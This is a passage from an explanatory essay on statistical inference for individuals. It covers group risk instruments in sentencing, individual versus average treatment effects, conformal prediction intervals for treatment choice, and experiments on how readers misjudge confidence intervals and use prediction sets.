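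Imrey and Dawid obtain narrower intervals by assuming that the log-odds of reoffending rise by the same amount from each category to the next, so that data from every category help to estimate the rates in the others. The interval for category 5 shrinks to 27 to 35 percent, and the overlap test now separates five levels of risk for VRAG and four for Static-99. But the assumption fits Static-99 less well. The observed rates in its two lowest categories fall outside the new intervals: 13 percent reoffended in the lowest, where the interval is 5 to 10 percent, and 7 percent in the next, where it is 9 to 14 percent.

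Both kinds of interval may still be too narrow. Imrey and Dawid warn that this tends to happen when researchers use the same people to choose an instrument's items and to estimate its rates. Rates can also go out of date or not apply in a different community. The best evidence on these problems comes from testing an instrument on new people. *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (Harris, Rice and Quinsey, 2008) cites more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related instrument, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. In most of these, the observed rates did not differ significantly from the published ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey helped develop the VRAG, and a small evaluation can miss a real difference. Even so, these evaluations test accuracy, which the intervals with n set to 1 do not.

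Hart, Michie and Cooke answered that statistical methods had beaten clinical judgement in only about 45 percent of the studies in a well-known review, and that clinicians had done equally well or better in the rest. They advised against "betting big on the toss of a single coin". But if one method is more accurate on average and nobody can tell in advance where it will fail, it is still the better choice for a single case. It may still not be accurate enough to justify locking someone up. If a court confined everyone in VRAG category 7, about 45 of every 100 would not have reoffended during the follow-up period.

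### What courts and evaluators have done since

Some American judges have excluded evidence about group risk because it does not concern the defendant. *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* (Slobogin, 2025) lists such decisions from courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana. Slobogin thinks these rulings are mistaken, because the same rule would stop experts from describing the usual symptoms of schizophrenia or the conditions that make eyewitnesses unreliable. Without such evidence, judges and jurors would fall back on their own generalisations, which may be worse.

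The US Supreme Court considered a related question in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). The main issue at trial was the defendant's knowledge, and an expert testified about whether most drug couriers know what they are carrying. The majority held that this testimony was not "about" the defendant's mental state, so the rule against expert opinions on that subject did not exclude it. The dissent asked how it could then be relevant. Slobogin sides with the majority because a fact about most couriers can be evidence about one of them without settling what that person knew.

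Critics have also raised this objection against sentencing software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk algorithm, but not to treat them as decisive. Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017) objected that COMPAS cannot make predictions about individual defendants because it uses group statistics. COMPAS indeed cannot predict a defendant's outcome or the defendant's own risk, but the same is true of every method that draws on experience with other people.

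Slobogin argues that courts should instead ask whether the instrument's developers tested it on people like the defendant, and whether its stated probabilities match observed rates. By these standards, *Loomis* is open to a different criticism, because the court noted that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin but still allowed judges to use the scores and let the developer keep its method secret. Slobogin also asks whether a score measures what is legally relevant. The VRAG estimates risk over seven or ten years and its developers counted simple assaults as violence, so its rates are a poor guide to whether someone will commit a serious attack in the few months before a trial.

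Professional advice is also divided. Mossman writes that DeClue and Zavodny relied on Hart and Cooke's study when they advised evaluators in 2014 not to report estimates of individual risk. Hanson and Howard recommended reporting the group's rate as a fact about the group. In Jones's case, an evaluator might write that 35 percent of people in the same VRAG category reoffended during the study, and that Jones's risk may be higher or lower because of factors the instrument does not measure.

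## Choosing a treatment when individual effects cannot be seen

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug will see only one of two possible outcomes for the patient, Y(1) with the drug or Y(0) without it. The *individual treatment effect* is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). The *conditional average treatment effect* is the average of this difference among people with the same features. It equals their mean outcome with the drug minus their mean outcome without it, so a randomised trial can estimate it by comparing people who received the drug with others who didn't.

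Suppose a trial gives a blood-pressure drug to 1,000 patients like the one in the running example and leaves another 1,000 untreated. The untreated patients average 135 mmHg and the treated ones 127, with a standard deviation of 12 in each arm. The standard error of the difference is 12 × √(2/1000), or 0.54. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect therefore runs from about −9.1 to −6.9 mmHg, so the drug clearly lowers blood pressure on average.

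The prediction interval for one patient's effect also depends on rho, the correlation between that patient's two outcomes. If the outcomes are jointly bell-shaped, the interval is

−8 ± 1.96 × 12 × √(2(1 − rho))

| Correlation | 95% interval for one patient's effect | Patients whose pressure the drug raises |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −55.0 to 39.0 | 37% |
| 0 | −41.3 to 25.3 | 32% |
| 0.5 | −31.5 to 15.5 | 25% |
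| 0.9 | −18.5 to 2.5 | 7% |
| 1 | exactly −8 | 0% |

Every interval except the last includes zero. The confidence interval seems to support prescribing the drug, while the prediction interval seems to show that it may not help this patient.

### Why no trial reveals the correlation

In one possible population, the drug lowers everyone's pressure by exactly 8. In another, it reverses the order of the patients, so that someone 10 above the untreated average without the drug would be 10 below the treated average with it. The correlation between untreated and treated pressure is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second. Both populations have the same bell curve of untreated pressures and the same bell curve of treated pressures. Because each patient contributes to only one of the two curves, a trial like this cannot distinguish the populations, however large it is. A crossover trial, which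 gives each patient both options in turn, can help if the patient's condition stays the same between periods.

Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem. In an example from Dawid and Senn's *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), 49 percent of treated patients recover, compared with 21 percent of untreated patients. If treatment harms h percent of patients, meaning that they would recover only without it, then it must help 28 + h percent. But the trial shows only that h is between 0 and 21.

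The individual effect is −1 for a patient whom treatment harms, 1 for one it helps, and 0 for everyone else. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, show that if the recovery rate in both arms lies between 5 and 95 percent, the only 95 percent prediction interval that is valid for every possible correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment contains all three values.

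They also simulate a trial of 50,000 people in which treatment cures 3 percent, harms 1 percent and makes no difference to the rest. The confidence interval for the average effect runs from 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points, but the 95 percent prediction set for one person's effect contains only zero, because at most about 4 percent of people can have an outcome that depends on treatment. Both results are correct, and treating a million such people would produce about 20,000 more recoveries than treating none.

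### Conformal intervals for the effect

Conformal prediction needs past prediction errors, but nobody has ever observed an error in predicting an individual effect. In *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, Lei and Candès avoid this problem by predicting the outcome that was not observed. Suppose a treated patient in the trial has a blood pressure of 130, and the 95 percent interval for an untreated patient with the same features is 111.5 to 158.5. Subtracting this interval from 130 gives an interval from −28.5 to 18.5 for the treatment's effect on that patient.

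For a new patient, neither outcome has been observed. The simplest method builds a 97.5 percent interval for each outcome. The lowest possible difference is then the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the highest is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. Each interval misses at most 2.5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5 percent, however the outcomes are correlated. With large samples, the blood-pressure example gives −8 ± 53.8, or about −62 to 46.

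This interval is wide because it must allow for every way of pairing the two bell curves. Some pairing would put more than 5 percent of patients outside any narrower interval centred on −8. *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect* shows how further assumptions can narrow it. Assuming that the two outcomes are independent given the features reduces the margin only to 53.7, because the method still subtracts opposite ends. Assuming bell-shaped noise with equal spread in both arms and a correlation of at least zero reduces it to 33.3, which matches the row for zero correlation in the table. The coverage guarantee under this last set of assumptions holds only in large samples, and only if the model's estimates approach the true means. In simulations with a curved relationship, a linear model did not meet the second condition, and its coverage stayed below the target.

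These methods also assume that nothing outside the recorded features influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Randomisation ensures this in a trial, and the analyst knows each patient's probability of treatment, so the simple method has guaranteed coverage at any sample size. With ordinary medical records, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities. Coverage for each outcome is then approximately right in large samples if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome percentiles are estimated well.

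Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that some such extra condition is necessary. Without one, any method that is valid for every distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length. In part of the proof, they fill in each person's missing outcome so that everyone's effect equals some chosen number, such as 5,000. The filled-in population may break the assumption about who gets treated, but nobody can detect this from a sample when no two people have the same features.

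Lei and Candès also offer a shorter interval for new patients. They compute an interval for each patient in one part of the data, as for the patient at 130, and train a model to predict the interval's two ends from the features. This version has no coverage guarantee, though it reached its target coverage in their simulations. Tao and colleagues give a simple case in which a nominal 90 percent interval covers only 75.5 percent of new patients' effects, however large the sample. Coverage falls short because the interval allows for uncertainty about only one outcome, which is right for people in the study, but both outcomes are unknown for a new patient.

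Even the shorter intervals rarely show whether an effect is positive or negative. Lei and Candès applied them to data modelled on a national trial of a learning-mindset programme. No interval lay entirely above zero until the target coverage fell below 75 percent, and none lay entirely below zero even at 50 percent.

Outside knowledge about the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment helps more. Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, argue that this correlation is often positive. Their example is a blood-pressure trial, where stiff arteries, genes and long-term habits raise a patient's pressure with or without the drug. If these shared causes account for 90 percent of the variance in each arm, and the remaining causes are independent, the correlation is 0.9.

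Extra measurements on some of the patients can give a lower limit on the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. The new test described earlier split the untreated patients into halves whose means differed by 16 mmHg, and this difference accounted for 64 of the variance of 144. If the treated halves also differ by 16 mmHg, the method of Bodik and colleagues gives a correlation of at least 64/144, or 0.44, assuming that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated within each half. The interval for one patient then shrinks to about −33 to 17 mmHg. Without that assumption, which the trial cannot test, the lower limit falls to −0.11.

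### What the choice of treatment requires

The expected loss of treating depends only on the distribution of Y(1), and the expected loss of not treating depends only on the distribution of Y(0). A trial estimates the two distributions separately, so the doctor does not need to know the correlation between Y(1) and Y(0).

In the blood-pressure example, the chance of passing 160 is 1.86 percent without the drug and 0.30 percent with it. With the same losses as before, an H of 100 gives an expected loss of 1.86 without treatment and 1.30 with it, so the doctor should treat. When H is 20, the expected losses are 0.37 and 1.06, so the doctor should not treat. Both answers hold for every row of the table, including the one in which the drug raises the pressure of 37 percent of patients. An interval for the individual effect that includes zero is therefore no reason to withhold the drug.

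A cautious doctor who decides by ranges should still compare the range of outcomes with the drug to the range without it. The 95 percent interval runs from 111.5 to 158.5 without the drug and from 103.5 to 150.5 with it. If lower pressure is better and the drug's drawbacks are negligible, treatment has the better worst case. The interval for the effect can make treatment look worse only because it compares a bad outcome with treatment to a good outcome without it.

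Dawid and Senn make the same argument about recovery. In their example, 49 percent of patients recover if a doctor treats everyone, and no other rule based on the same information does better. If the doctor treated nobody because any one patient might be harmed, 28 fewer patients in every 100 would recover.

*Personalized Decision Making* (2022) takes the opposing view that limits on individual effects are sometimes narrow enough to guide accurate personal decisions. Mueller and Pearl support a similar view with an example in which a treatment has the same average effect in men and women but is safe for women and harmful for some men. They combine trial results with records of how patients fared when they chose for themselves. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that Mueller and Pearl used those records only in the analysis of individual effects.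 It shows that an analysis based on each treatment's own results, using the same information, always reaches the same conclusion about whether the treatment is harmful. The records are valuable in this example because a patient's choice, like any other feature, can be a clue to their health.

### When harming someone counts for more

The individual effect does matter to a doctor who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. In the recovery example, suppose that helping a patient has a value of 1 and harming one has a cost of k. With h again the percentage harmed, the doctor should treat when

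28 + h > k × h

If k is below 2.33, treatment is better for every h up to 21, so the doctor should treat everyone even without knowing h. If k is 3, treatment is better only when h is below 14. The trial cannot show whether h is below 14, and enrolling more patients would not change that.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, find exactly which losses avoid this difficulty. Ordinary data can rank decision rules by their expected loss only if the loss is *additive*, a sum of terms that each involve just one of the possible outcomes. An extra penalty for harm is not additive, because a patient counts as harmed only if they would both do badly with treatment and do well without it. With two options, every additive loss gives the same ranking as some ordinary loss that depends only on the outcome that occurs. A doctor deciding whether to treat therefore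 either does not need individual effects or cannot learn enough about them from the trial.

With three or more options, an additive loss can lead to a different choice from any ordinary loss. Koch and Imai describe a judge who may release, supervise or detain a defendant and regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That regret depends on a single unseen outcome, so an analyst can estimate its average from data on released defendants.

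Dawid and Senn consider any rule that gives up recoveries unethical. Their objection is strong when the patient only wants to recover, since a 49 percent chance of recovery is better than a 21 percent chance, whichever patients the treatment harms. It is weaker for a doctor who accepts a special duty not to cause injury. That doctor should state k and report the whole range of h, or look for features that identify the patients at risk.

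### One prediction set for each treatment

Zheng and Jin, in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (July 2026), extend the case for acting on ranges without using individual effects. They build a separate prediction set for each action's outcome, and the max-min rule picks the action whose set has the best worst case.

Ordinary 95 percent coverage for each set is not enough to support this rule. Suppose the sets for two drugs each miss the outcomes of a different 5 percent of patients, and the predictions for those patients are far too optimistic. The rule selects the drug with the more optimistic set, so all of these patients could get the drug whose set is wrong for them. Then 10 percent of patients would have outcomes outside the set used to choose their treatment.

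Zheng and Jin instead ask for *policy-coupled coverage*. If a(x) is the action that the rule picks for features x, and C(x, a) is the set for action a, the requirement is

P( Y(a(X)) ∈ C(X, a(X)) ) ≥ 1 − alpha

As with a single set, the lowest utility in the chosen set is then a lower bound on the patient's utility that holds for at least a share 1 − alpha of patients on average. Zheng and Jin prove that if the decision maker knows only this coverage, the max-min rule gives the highest average lower bound in the worst case. Kiyani and colleagues' result that using well-chosen sets loses nothing also holds here.

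The difficulty in practice is that changing the sets can change the actions, which changes the outcomes that the sets must cover. Their method therefore settles the actions first:

1. Fit a model of the outcomes under each action on one part of the data.
2. Use a second part to choose an action for every set of features.
3. In a third part, keep only the people who happened to receive the chosen action, and weight each by one divided by their probability of receiving it.
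4. Adjust the sets on these people until coverage is high enough, in a way that leaves the chosen actions unchanged.

The guarantee requires the analyst to know the probabilities in step 3, as in a randomised trial, but it does not involve the correlation between outcomes.

In simulations with three actions and four outcomes, the method's coverage was close to the target. RAC, the earlier method that uses one set for all actions, had coverage slightly below the target because it does not account for the effect of actions on outcomes. The new method also had the highest average promised utility.

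The test on real data used a randomised marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two-thirds of whom received an email. Sending an email had a utility of 0.90 if the customer then visited the website and 0.10 if they did not. Sending nothing had a utility of 0.25 if the customer visited and 0.40 if they did not. At every level of alpha from 2 to 20 percent, the promised utility was higher with the new method than with RAC, and coverage was near the target. When alpha was small, both methods assigned emails to very few customers, and the gain came from ruling out a visit more often among customers who were not emailed. At larger values, the new method assigned more emails.

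The utility reported for each method is the worst value in the chosen set, not the average utility that customers' behaviour produced. Neither experiment included a rule that maximises expected utility. The results are good evidence for using separate sets rather than a single shared one, but they don't show whether a marketer who cares about average results should use sets at all.

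## How people read the two kinds of interval

Readers need to know which kind of interval they are looking at before they act on it, but charts often show both kinds as the same bar around an average. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a count of such bars in *Nature Methods* in 2012. Of these, 49 percent showed the standard error, which measures uncertainty about a mean, and 42 percent showed the standard deviation of individual outcomes. For another 5 percent, the authors did not say which they had used. Trained readers also misinterpret confidence intervals. In another study the paper cites, researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a list of statements about confidence intervals, all of which were false.

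### One effect drawn two ways

Hofman and colleagues recruited 2,400 people online for an imaginary contest and excluded 49 who had taken part in a pilot, which left 2,351. Each participant would slide a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, and the longer slide would win 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a better boulder. Slides averaged 100 metres with the standard boulder and 104 with the better one, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both, so a player who rented the better boulder would win 57 percent of the time.

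All participants saw a chart of the two averages with error bars. For some, the bars showed 95 percent confidence intervals computed from 1,000 slides of each boulder, which reached about 1 metre either side of the average. For others, they showed 95 percent prediction intervals for a single slide, which reached 30 metres either side. The two confidence intervals were far apart, while the prediction intervals overlapped almost completely.

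Participants then gave the most they would pay for the better boulder and estimated their chance of winning with it. The main analysis kept the 1,743 people who correctly put the chance with the standard boulder at 50 percent. These are the averages for those whose caption described only the interval in their chart:

| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
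| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct payment, 250 × (0.57 − 0.50), assumes a player who cares only about average winnings. The same formula applied to the participants' own estimates gives 90 for the first group and 42.5 for the second, close to what they offered. Mistaken odds seem to account for most of the overpayment, and attitudes to risk for a smaller part.

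Anyone who mistook the confidence intervals for the range of single slides would expect the better boulder to win almost every time. Many participants probably made this mistake, because in a second experiment the most common estimate of its chance of winning from confidence intervals was close to 100 percent, even for this small effect. Participants who saw prediction intervals made a smaller error, but they still offered almost three times what the boulder was worth.

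In a winner-takes-all contest, the value of the better boulder depends on how often its slide beats the other's, so a player needs to know how much slides vary. If the game had paid 10 Ice Dollars per metre, the better boulder would have been worth 40 on average, and a player could have calculated this from the two means alone. Participants in the second experiment estimated the means well from every display. The experiments are therefore evidence against using confidence intervals for decisions that depend on individual outcomes, but provide little evidence about decisions that depend on the average.

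Some participants saw the same charts with a longer caption that described both kinds of interval. The caption helped, but they still relied heavily on the picture. The gap in payments fell from 30 to 18, with averages of 72 for confidence intervals and 54 for prediction intervals. The gap in the estimated chance of winning shrank even more, from 1.29 to 0.40 in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

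Extra text helped less in *Not a panacea*, a study of medical students who read short summaries of research. The summaries gave p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if a treatment had no effect. Adding means, standard deviations and Cohen's d did not systematically reduce the students' misreadings. In a summary about high blood fats, at least 61 percent of students inferred that a result mattered clinically because it was statistically significant. Fewer did so when the summary also gave Cohen's d, but the summary's wording was inconsistent with its numbers, which may have confused some students.

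### Rescaled axes, animation and a larger effect

The first result may have arisen simply because the confidence-interval chart magnified the difference. Its axis ran from 99 to 105 metres, so a gap of 4 metres filled most of it. On the prediction-interval chart, which ran from 70 to 130, the same gap took up a fifteenth of the height. Hofman and colleagues tested this explanation in their second experiment by drawing confidence intervals on the wider axis.

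They also tried an animation, which showed one random slide of each boulder per frame at 2.5 frames a second. Viewers could estimate the chance of winning by noticing how often the better boulder went further. The animation was a useful benchmark for the other displays because it suits this question unusually well.

The researchers recruited 2,400 people and analysed the 1,830 who passed the same check. After giving a price and a chance of winning, participants described the slides they expected by placing 100 balls in 20 distance bins for each boulder. The spread of the balls showed how variable they believed the slides to be. For the small effect, the averages were as follows:

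| Display | Most they would pay | Standard deviation implied by the balls |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | about 11 m |
| Confidence intervals, wider axis | 70 | about 11 m |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | about 17.5 m |
| Animated slides | 49 | about 17.5 m |
| Correct value | 17.5 | 15.3 m |

The wider axis lowered the price people would pay, so magnification explains part of the error. It barely changed their beliefs about how much slides vary, and the chance of winning implied by their balls did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the ordinary confidence-interval chart. Readers can't work out the spread of individual slides from a confidence interval unless they know the sample size and multiply the interval's width by its square root, about 32 here.

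Half of the conditions used a larger effect, with an average of 116 metres for the better boulder. The true chance of winning was 76 percent and the correct payment was 65. People who saw prediction intervals or the animation came close to both figures, while those who saw confidence intervals on either axis overestimated them. Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to the size of the effect. The true chance was 19 percentage points higher for the large effect than for the small one, but the average estimate rose by only 3 points among people who saw the ordinary confidence intervals and by 10 points among those who saw prediction intervals or the animation. This is partly because many people who saw the ordinary confidence intervals already gave estimates near 100 percent for the small effect, which left little room for an increase.

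These results suggest that readers shown prediction intervals judge large effects accurately but somewhat overestimate small ones. Hofman and colleagues point out that most published effects are small, and small effects are where readers made their largest mistakes.

### The same mistake among experts

The participants in the boulder game were all members of the public. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) tested medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track university faculty. In three randomised experiments, they presented the same scientific findings with the uncertainty in the estimate, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Even these highly trained readers could greatly overestimate a treatment's effect when they saw only the uncertainty in the estimate.

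Showing readers both kinds of interval made their judgements more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the findings unchanged. Authors who add the spread of outcomes therefore need not expect readers to dismiss the result.

The blood-pressure drug from the previous section shows how much a doctor could misjudge individual outcomes from confidence intervals. The trial's confidence intervals for average pressure are 135 ± 0.7 mmHg without the drug and 127 ± 0.7 with it. On a chart, the two arms would look completely separate, but a randomly chosen treated patient would have lower pressure than a randomly chosen untreated patient only 68 percent of the time. That figure comes from comparing different people, as in the boulder contest, so it is not the share of patients whose pressure the drug lowers.

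*Graphs of averages exaggerate and sow disagreement* measured the misreading more directly, by asking people to sketch the data points they thought lay behind a plotted average. Across 40 replications, the sketches exaggerated the differences between groups, whatever the type of plot, its subject or the participants' education. In three of four cases tested, the sketches were less accurate than blind guesses. Plotting the individual data points along with the mean made people's answers more accurate and more alike, and people rated these charts more favourably. A plot of points also shows skewed or clustered outcomes, which a single bar conceals.

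Hofman and colleagues suspected that the error could also reinforce stereotypes if readers take a reliable difference between two groups' averages to mean that every member of one group outperforms every member of the other. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) examined charts of social outcomes and concluded that hiding variability within groups can encourage stereotyping.

### Choosing an answer with the help of a prediction set

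Experiments with conformal prediction have mostly used sets of labels instead of numerical intervals. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) argued in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that earlier work had not properly tested whether such sets help people. One group had used simulated experts, and another had chosen by hand which images to show, which breaks the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires.

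They ran a randomised trial with 450 paid members of the public and three tasks. Participants had to name a common object photographed from an odd angle, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The first task had 20 possible answers and the others had 10 each. For every task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set and told participants what it was.

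| Task | Stated coverage | Average size of conformal set | Model's top answer correct | Gain over three-label sets (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 83% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 67% | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 91% | 0.7 |

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-label sets in all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. In the emotions task, for example, accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three-label sets. The gains over working alone were larger, with a Cohen's d of 0.8 to 1.0. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the names task.

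Cresswell and colleagues argue that conformal sets improved on three-label sets because they are smaller on average and because their varying size indicates how uncertain the model is. The design cannot separate these two effects. There is also a simpler possible explanation. A conformal set with a single label reveals the model's first choice, whereas a list of three labels in no stated order hides it, and conformal sets helped most when they had a single label. No group saw the model's top answer by itself or its probabilities, so the trial shows only that conformal sets are better than one rather uninformative alternative.

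People would sometimes have done even better by copying the model's top answer. In the emotions task, that answer was right 67 percent of the time, 8 points more often than people who had the model's sets to help them. The model was also more accurate than they were in the names task. People outperformed the model only in the objects task, with or without its help, although they saw each photograph for just 0.22 seconds.

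Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95, 92 and 99 percent of the time in the three tasks, about as often as the stated coverage would suggest. This could mean that they understood the guarantee, but the overall rates don't show whether they chose outside the set when it was wrong, which is the only time doing so helps. Participants also saw the correct answer after every choice, so they could learn from experience how far to trust the sets, whereas a doctor who predicts a patient's five-year risk has to wait years for that feedback.

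### Larger sets, weaker models and unfamiliar images

Cresswell and colleagues then recruited another 150 people to test less helpful sets. In the emotions task, a less efficient conformal procedure increased the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent. A drop this small could be due to chance, but it fits the rest of the data, because people were less accurate with larger sets and the less efficient procedure produced fewer sets with one label.

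People also found the cases with large sets harder without help, so part of the lower accuracy comes from the difficulty of the cases. A clinic could use set size to decide which cases to give more attention, though the stated coverage may not hold for cases with large sets.

In the objects task, the researchers replaced the model with a weaker one whose top answer was right 61 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. The better model improved conformal sets much more than three-label sets, since it could often narrow a conformal set to one label. But even the better model was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, and its sets for those objects tended to make people less accurate than they were alone. This harm did not show up in average accuracy, much as poor coverage in a small group does not show up in marginal coverage.

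Jessica Hullman's laboratory ran a harder test in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, which Hullman summarised in a 2024 blog post. People labelled images with no help, with a model's top label and its probability score, with the top 10 labels and their scores, or with a conformal set aimed at 95 percent coverage. The researchers took some images from the same population as the model's training data and altered others so that they no longer resembled it.

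On the familiar images, conformal sets offered little advantage over either display with scores, and they reduced accuracy for some kinds of image. The sets averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On the altered images, these averages rose to about 17 and 61, and some sets had more than 100 labels, but people were still slightly more accurate with them than with the top label or the top 10.

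The study does not establish that sets are the safer choice when the population changes, because the displays differed in more than their form. Among the altered images that participants saw, the conformal set contained the correct label 95 percent of the time, the list of 10 contained it 83 percent of the time, and the top label was correct 70 percent of the time. People with the sets therefore had the right answer in front of them more often. The sets' coverage also stayed close to the guaranteed level for these images. Hullman would have liked to test cases in which the stated coverage was false, but with these alterations that would have meant picking images specially to make the sets fail. The study therefore does not show how people behave when a set's actual coverage is far below the stated 95 percent, which could happen after an unnoticed change at a hospital.

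The two laboratories' results can be reconciled. Cresswell and colleagues found clear benefits from sets of about two labels, compared with a display that gave no probabilities, whereas Hullman's group found little benefit from sets of 11 or more, compared with displays that did give probabilities. We would expect both results if a set helps mainly by narrowing the options, and if people can also use the information about relative likelihood that a set leaves out.

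### From naming an object to treating a patient

Evidence that people choose well from sets of image labels may not carry over to intervals for noisy outcomes. Image labelling has very little outcome noise. Someone with enough time can usually tell that a photograph shows a bucket, so a large set of labels reflects the model's inability to recognise what is in the picture, and people can often pick the right label by looking. A prediction interval for a patient's blood pressure is wide mainly because patients with the same features differ, so a doctor cannot look at a range from 111.5 to 158.5 mmHg and pick the pressure that the patient will have.

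These experiments also score decisions by how often people gave the correct answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* gives two reasons why this is a poor general measure. First, a doctor may correctly judge melanoma to be the most likely diagnosis and still be wrong about one patient. Second, if missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor may be right to test for it even when psoriasis is more likely. In the blood-pressure example with H = 100, a doctor who treats nobody would be scored "correct" for more than 98 percent of patients, even though treating them all is the better policy.

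Hullman and colleagues also found that applied researchers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. This is the same mistake as applying a confidence interval's 95 percent to the one interval at hand. If specialists who publish on the method make it, doctors and patients are likely to make it too. Neither of the labelling studies tested whether people understood that coverage is an average.

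Most participants in these studies were members of the public making low-stakes choices. Hullman acknowledged that a medical decision would have been a better test than labelling images, but physicians are hard to recruit. A randomised study registered at the University of California, San Francisco, addresses part of this gap by giving physicians, nurse practitioners and other clinicians written cases with output from an AI model. It tests whether continual updates to the model's estimates, a measure of their uncertainty, or both improve diagnostic accuracy and trust.

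Few experiments compare an interval for the mean with a conformal interval for the same decision. The boulder game comes closest, but its prediction intervals came from a known bell curve, and players were choosing a price in a game. The blood-pressure patient would be a harder test. Neither the interval for the mean nor the patient's 95 percent prediction interval reaches the harmful level of 160, so a doctor who checks only whether the interval includes 160 would withhold treatment with either one. Yet treatment is the better choice when H = 100. Researchers could show some doctors the first interval, some the second and some the 1.86 percent risk, tell all of them how bad the harm is, and compare the average losses from their decisions.
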